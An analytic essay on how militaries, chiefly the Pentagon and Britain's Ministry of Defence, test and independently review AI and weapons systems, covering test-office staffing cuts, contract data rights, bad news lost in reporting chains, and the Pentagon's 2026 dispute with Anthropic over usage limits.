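Some professional AI assessors agree. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of a method for outside reviews and reports what experts thought of it. Two of the experts stressed a continuing partnership between the assessors and the developer. The paper also concludes that when money is short, a review may be most valuable early, while the developer is still deciding what the system is for. These are opinions and early trials rather than a comparison of results, but they fit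 the Pentagon test office's complaint that its late tests find faults engineers should have found sooner.

A simple sum shows when closeness is worth having. A review prevents harm only if the reviewer finds a fault, reports it, and gets someone to act:

chance of a fix = chance of finding × chance of reporting × chance of action

In an invented example, an insider finds 80% of serious faults, reports 60% of those, and persuades the manager to act on 90% of the reports, so about 43% of the faults get fixed. An outsider finds only 50%, reports 95% of those, and gets action on 60% of the reports, so about 29% get fixed.

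The result changes when a fault is embarrassing enough to end the programme. If the insider would report only 30% of such faults, the share that gets fixed falls to 22%, which is lower than the outsider's share. An army therefore needs outsiders most for faults that its own people are reluctant to report. If the two reviewers work separately and their successes are independent, using both would fix about 59% of the ordinary faults. The real gain would be smaller, because both would tend to miss the same difficult faults.

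Civil aviation has made wide use of reviewers who work for the manufacturer. US regulators let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because those employees knew the aircraft best. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The crashes show why someone outside the company needs to see the assumptions behind its most important calculations. They don't show that delegation always fails, since many safe aircraft were certified under similar arrangements.

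### When reviews changed decisions

In the clearest success, realistic trials ended the Sergeant York gun program in 1985, although the Army had already begun buying the gun. But the Army made its main changes to Patriot only after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, despite the system's poor test results and Hawley's warning.

The test office existed in law by the time of both decisions, so its independence can't explain why one programme ended and the other continued. The weapons also differed in what they could already do. Patriot was useful against ballistic missiles, so cancelling it would have left troops with less protection. Its test results gave the Army a better reason to restrict its use near friendly aircraft than to cancel it.

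In a more recent civilian case, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, an AI tool for suicide prevention, in January 2023 after deciding that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Biometric Update, summarising a GAO study, reports that officials recorded no lessons from the project. Emergency-management officials likewise kept no record of the weaknesses they had pointed out to an AI supplier. People inside the agencies made these judgements, which supports the argument that insiders can deliver bad news, at least when the consequences are modest.

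Auditors have had less success in getting the Pentagon to act. GAO can examine records and publish what it finds, but it can't make the Pentagon change a programme. In October 2026 it asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on related AI issues, presumably because the department had not already done so.

This evidence is a weak basis for choosing between kinds of reviewer. The Sergeant York and Patriot cases predate modern machine learning, the SoKAT decision wasn't military, and GAO's recommendations concern management more than the accuracy of any one system. Other cases are secret, or go unnoticed because engineers fixed the fault when they heard that testers were coming and no programme was cancelled. A military could gather better evidence by recording, for each serious finding, who made it, what officials did about it and how the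 system later performed. After some years it could check whether outsiders' findings were more often right than insiders', and whether officials had acted on either.

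## Why defence organisations adopt these checks slowly or bypass them

The Pentagon and Britain's Ministry of Defence already have rules calling for most of the checks described so far. Officials sometimes skip a check to save time, but more often it doesn't happen because nobody with the right skills is free, the programme falls outside the testers' remit, or the contract doesn't give testers the access they need.

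### Fewer people to do the checking

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. In June 2026 GAO published the number of the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
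| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

News reports on the same GAO study give a higher figure for the office's size before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. The extra posts may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. Military Times (2026) reports that one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which probably included AI.

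Hegseth's memo gave efficiency as the reason. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the Pentagon to get good weapons to the forces quickly. MeriTalk quotes Hegseth as expecting to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he argued more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department would accept more faulty purchases so that troops would less often lack a weapon they needed.

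That may be a good trade, but nobody can judge it without estimating both risks. In an August letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the Senate and House armed services committees complained that the department had offered no analysis to justify the cuts to the test office. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found a similar problem across the Pentagon, which shed more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10% of the total, without consistently analysing the effects.

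The number of programmes the test office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

The list shrank by about a third, but the number of posts in the four warfare areas fell by more than half, from 62 in May 2025 to 28 in January 2026. As a result, the number of programmes per post rose from about 4.3 to 6.2. These figures are rough because GAO's table excludes military staff and not everyone in a warfare area assesses programmes.

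The office's action officers told GAO that they had been given more programmes to assess, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. An officer without that background can check that a test followed its plan, but may not notice that the plan left out the kind of jamming an enemy would use. The action officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had fewer secure rooms for reading classified results.

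The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Lower-ranking action officers, who supervised no one, took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. These officers may find it harder to tell a general that a test is inadequate.

Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office was cut and who have an interest in seeing it restored. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk, not a case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. But such a case might take years to come to light, and a smaller test office is less likely to find it.

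Congress has tried to protect the office's budget. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out their legal duties. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth want the cuts reversed.

The office shows some signs of recovery. It regained 15 posts between June 2025 and January 2026, and the defence bill that negotiators released in December has a section on its deputy directors. But Congress had also given the office 60 days from the enactment of a spending law to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and it had not done so by May 2026.

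### Programmes that take a faster route

The Pentagon buys some equipment through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for prototypes and products that a military service expects to finish within about five years. Programmes on this route skip many of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon's test office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110.

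The law makes the office responsible for major programmes and doesn't explicitly mention the middle tier. The action officers told GAO they worried that the armed services could choose this faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The low share on the list doesn't prove that any service has done this, because some of the other 95 or so efforts may be small or years away from a test worth overseeing. The services' own agencies can still test them.

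The faster route may bring testers in too late, even when nobody intends to avoid testing. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for major programmes and the middle tier largely left out practices GAO recommends, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for buying software and for urgent needs included some of them. An AI program bought as software might therefore get better-timed tests than the same program inside a drone built through the middle tier.

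Contracts offer another way to move faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using what are called "other transaction agreements". Most federal purchasing rules don't apply to these agreements, so they appeal to companies that worry about their intellectual property or don't want to set up special accounts for the government. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that they don't always include the standard clauses, so officials have to decide which protections to write in. An official in a hurry could leave out the right to run independent tests without breaking any rules.

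Ordinary contracts can cause the same problem. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help local communities plan for disasters. Negotiating a new contract would have made it miss its deadlines, so it used an existing one. Officials then found that this contract did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award, although such testing might have improved it.

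For weapons, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the test office to oversee middle-tier programmes in some form. This would close the gap in the law, but the office would need more staff for it to have much effect. If the office added the other 95 middle-tier efforts to its 173 programmes without hiring anyone, each post in the four warfare areas would cover nearly ten programmes. Congress could reduce the burden by requiring oversight only of the middle-tier systems whose failures would do the most harm.

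The department could also improve the tests themselves by following GAO's advice to involve testers early. According to the lawmakers' August letter, the Pentagon and the services had not yet carried out any of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December.

### Offices that work out the same problems separately

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and six broad tenets in 2021, then divided the work into 64 tasks in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and each service or agency carries it out. This lets them adapt the guidance to their own work, but one may take months to solve a problem that another has already solved.

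The department created a Responsible AI Working Council in 2021 to prevent this, but the council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations said they had problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's October report, adds that the Air Force had trouble finding out about other organisations' practices while building its own oversight system. The council has met since then, but it still has no charter to set its duties or how often it meets.

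The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the other seven during the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move under the research chief. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, nearly four years after the department set them.

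GAO's survey of ten AI projects gives some idea of how the guidance worked in practice. Between June and August 2025, GAO questioned the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

EconoTimes reports that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and that seven had taken steps to plan what those bodies would do. Seven expected to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment.

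Six respondents told GAO that their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The four may have had safer systems or may have searched less thoroughly, and the answers don't show which.

Two services described practical barriers. The Marine Corps said that tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models.

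Some of the gaps may be harmless, because a few projects were at an early stage. The guidance is also weaker than a departmental instruction, which project managers must follow. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A project manager who ignores one of its tenets may face no consequences.

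GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR. That was only eight days after the report came out, too soon to infer much about the department's intentions.

GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon must define and identify that workforce before it can work out how many evaluators it lacks. In August 2024 it submitted a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further information.

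The department was similarly slow to give its buyers shared contract terms. In June 2022 it assigned the CDAO to produce a toolkit with standard wording on testing, monitoring and data rights, but the toolkit was still in development in September 2025. The team that Congress required in section 1533 could take over some of this work if it has the staff.

### Bad news that weakens on its way up

Programme managers get immediate credit for delivering a system on time. If they stop to investigate a worrying test result, the delay is visible but any accident it prevents is not. They also tend to change jobs every few years, so a fault may not appear until someone else is in charge. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened these incentives in November 2025 by announcing that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", and the AI strategy that followed measures projects largely by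 how fast they deploy software and how many people use it.

A warning can become weaker as it passes up through an organisation, even if no one lies. Suppose an engineer finds that a detector misses half of all launchers in haze. The team leader reports "reduced performance in some weather". The programme office adds that a fix is on the way, and the monthly summary lists the problem among a dozen others. Each statement may be true, but the official who approves the system never learns that it misses half the launchers in haze. If four managers in turn each passed on a serious warning without weakening it 80% of the time, about 41% of warnings would reach the top intact (0.8⁴).

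Britain's Ajax programme is a well-documented case from outside AI. General Dynamics is building the Ajax family of tracked armoured vehicles for the British Army, under a contract for 589 vehicles at about £5.5 billion. Noise and vibration in the early vehicles put the health of the soldiers testing them at risk, and the Ministry of Defence stopped trials in November 2020 and again in June 2021. By the end of 2021, the ministry had paid about £3.2 billion and General Dynamics had finished 26 vehicles.

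The Army had stated in a safety notice in December 2018, almost two years before the first halt, that the vehicle would need a design change to reduce vibration. David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, investigated and concluded in December 2021 that the ministry's procurement system did not treat safety as equal to cost, schedule and military capability. The Army had also tacitly expected soldiers to put up with noise and vibration.

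The ministry then asked Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, to find out why the warnings had not led to action sooner. Sheldon's 2023 review described officials reluctant to raise fundamental problems with their superiors, and poor relationships between the parts of the ministry that had to work together. Specialists in the Army's trials unit and the defence laboratory had too little influence. He gave these institutional problems more weight than individual misconduct, and recommended clearer ways for specialists to raise serious concerns with senior officials and ministers.

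The ministry accepted most of Sheldon's recommendations, but later events suggest that this has not solved the problem. In November 2025 a defence minister announced that Ajax was ready for its first operational use, after receiving written assurances that it was safe. Later that month about 30 soldiers fell ill after using the vehicles on an exercise, and the Army paused use of Ajax. The illnesses may not have had the same cause as the earlier injuries, and it is possible that nobody hid anything. Even so, the people who gave the assurances expressed more confidence than the vehicle's performance justified.

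Ajax is a single programme, studied because it went wrong, so it can't show how often officials soften bad news. But it suggests that AI programmes may have more trouble getting warnings acted on. Soldiers in Ajax could feel the vibration and hear the noise, and their complaints still took years to change decisions. A crew using an overconfident image classifier may notice nothing wrong, so the only warning may be a line in a test report.

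Letting testers report directly to the top would shorten the reporting chain. The Pentagon's operational test director already has that right, which is partly why there is a dispute over the office's staff. The House draft on AI incidents would instead protect people who report failures in good faith. Aviation's experience suggests such protection encourages reports, but a programme manager would still have to answer for the delay if a report led to more tests. An employer could reduce that pressure by judging managers partly on how well their systems work a few years after delivery, though it would have to keep track of both the managers and the systems.

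### Public reports that have disappeared

Militaries often have good reasons for secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a programme has skipped a test or ignored its results. For decades the operational test office published an unclassified annual report on major weapons and kept the more sensitive details secret.

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' August letter. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported at the end of August that the department had stopped making such reports public. The removed reports were unclassified, so protecting classified information can't by itself explain the change. Removing every report from every year also goes further than officials could justify by arguing that an enemy might learn something useful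 by combining many harmless details.

The law still requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version, with no limits on sharing, whenever the main report is restricted, so lawmakers could publish it themselves. POGO, a government watchdog, has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists in an online archive, but this preserves only the old evidence. The negotiated defence bill has a section on access to the annual reports, which may settle the matter if it becomes law.

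### Contracts that keep evaluators out

Evaluators can test a model without seeing its training data or code, but they can learn more from the results if they know what it was trained on. For example, if they knew that a vehicle detector had been trained only on desert images, they would test it first on images of forests. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information from competitors, and the contract determines the government's rights to see, use and share it. These "data rights" are difficult to add later, because by then the company knows that replacing its product would be expensive.

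GAO studied 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies and examined 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at all the agencies it consulted had difficulty settling ownership. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and staff still wanted more training after it. FEMA officials had not obtained certain rights over a tool that assessed disaster damage, so they could not share its outputs with other federal and state agencies. A military that failed to obtain such rights over a targeting model might be unable to send the model's outputs to an independent reviewer.

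Access is of limited use if the contract doesn't specify how well the model has to perform. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later told GAO that this left them unable to hold suppliers accountable for their weekly deliveries. They now write measures of model performance and more specific terms on data ownership into follow-on contracts. They also give several companies small contracts and test their products before committing to a larger purchase.

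Maven is the most encouraging sign that better contracts can help, because the same programme has bought models under both old and new terms. But the evidence is the officials' own account of their improvements. GAO doesn't give error rates for the two sets of models, so it isn't clear how much more reliable the new terms have made Maven.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms on testing and intellectual property in AI contracts. It also recommended testing products before buying them and having independent evaluators use data the supplier can't see. These are sensible rules for military buyers too, but the guidance exempts national security systems, which include most weapons and intelligence tools. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared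 federal repository. The department agreed, but until it does this, each new programme may have to relearn what Maven's staff learned from their early contracts.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was mainly about who decides how the military may use a model, but it was also about how much weight to give a supplier's doubts about reliability. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

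The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and department policy already governed autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that a private company should not be able to overrule military decisions. When they could not agree, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Bot Mutiny reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge.

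Evaluators could measure, at least in part, whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular weapon. They would need to define the task, the operating conditions and the acceptable error rate, then run the kinds of tests described earlier. Neither side appears to have published such a test. The Pentagon has a point that a maker's opinion can't replace one, since a company might present a moral or commercial preference as a technical judgement. But a maker has usually tested its model far more than any customer has, so its warning is a good reason to test the model before relying on it.

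The dispute could make other suppliers less willing to give such warnings. Companies that saw a competitor lose business after calling its own model unsuitable might be more guarded about their own models' weaknesses. There is no public evidence that any company has done so, and suppliers have a reason to be frank, because a disaster involving their model would damage their reputation.

Hegseth's strategy calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and GAO notes that the Pentagon now treats this as part of Responsible AI. Removing those limits doesn't give evaluators any more information about a model. When the Pentagon negotiates a contract for unrestricted lawful use, it could also ask for the maker's full test results and the right to run its own tests on every version.
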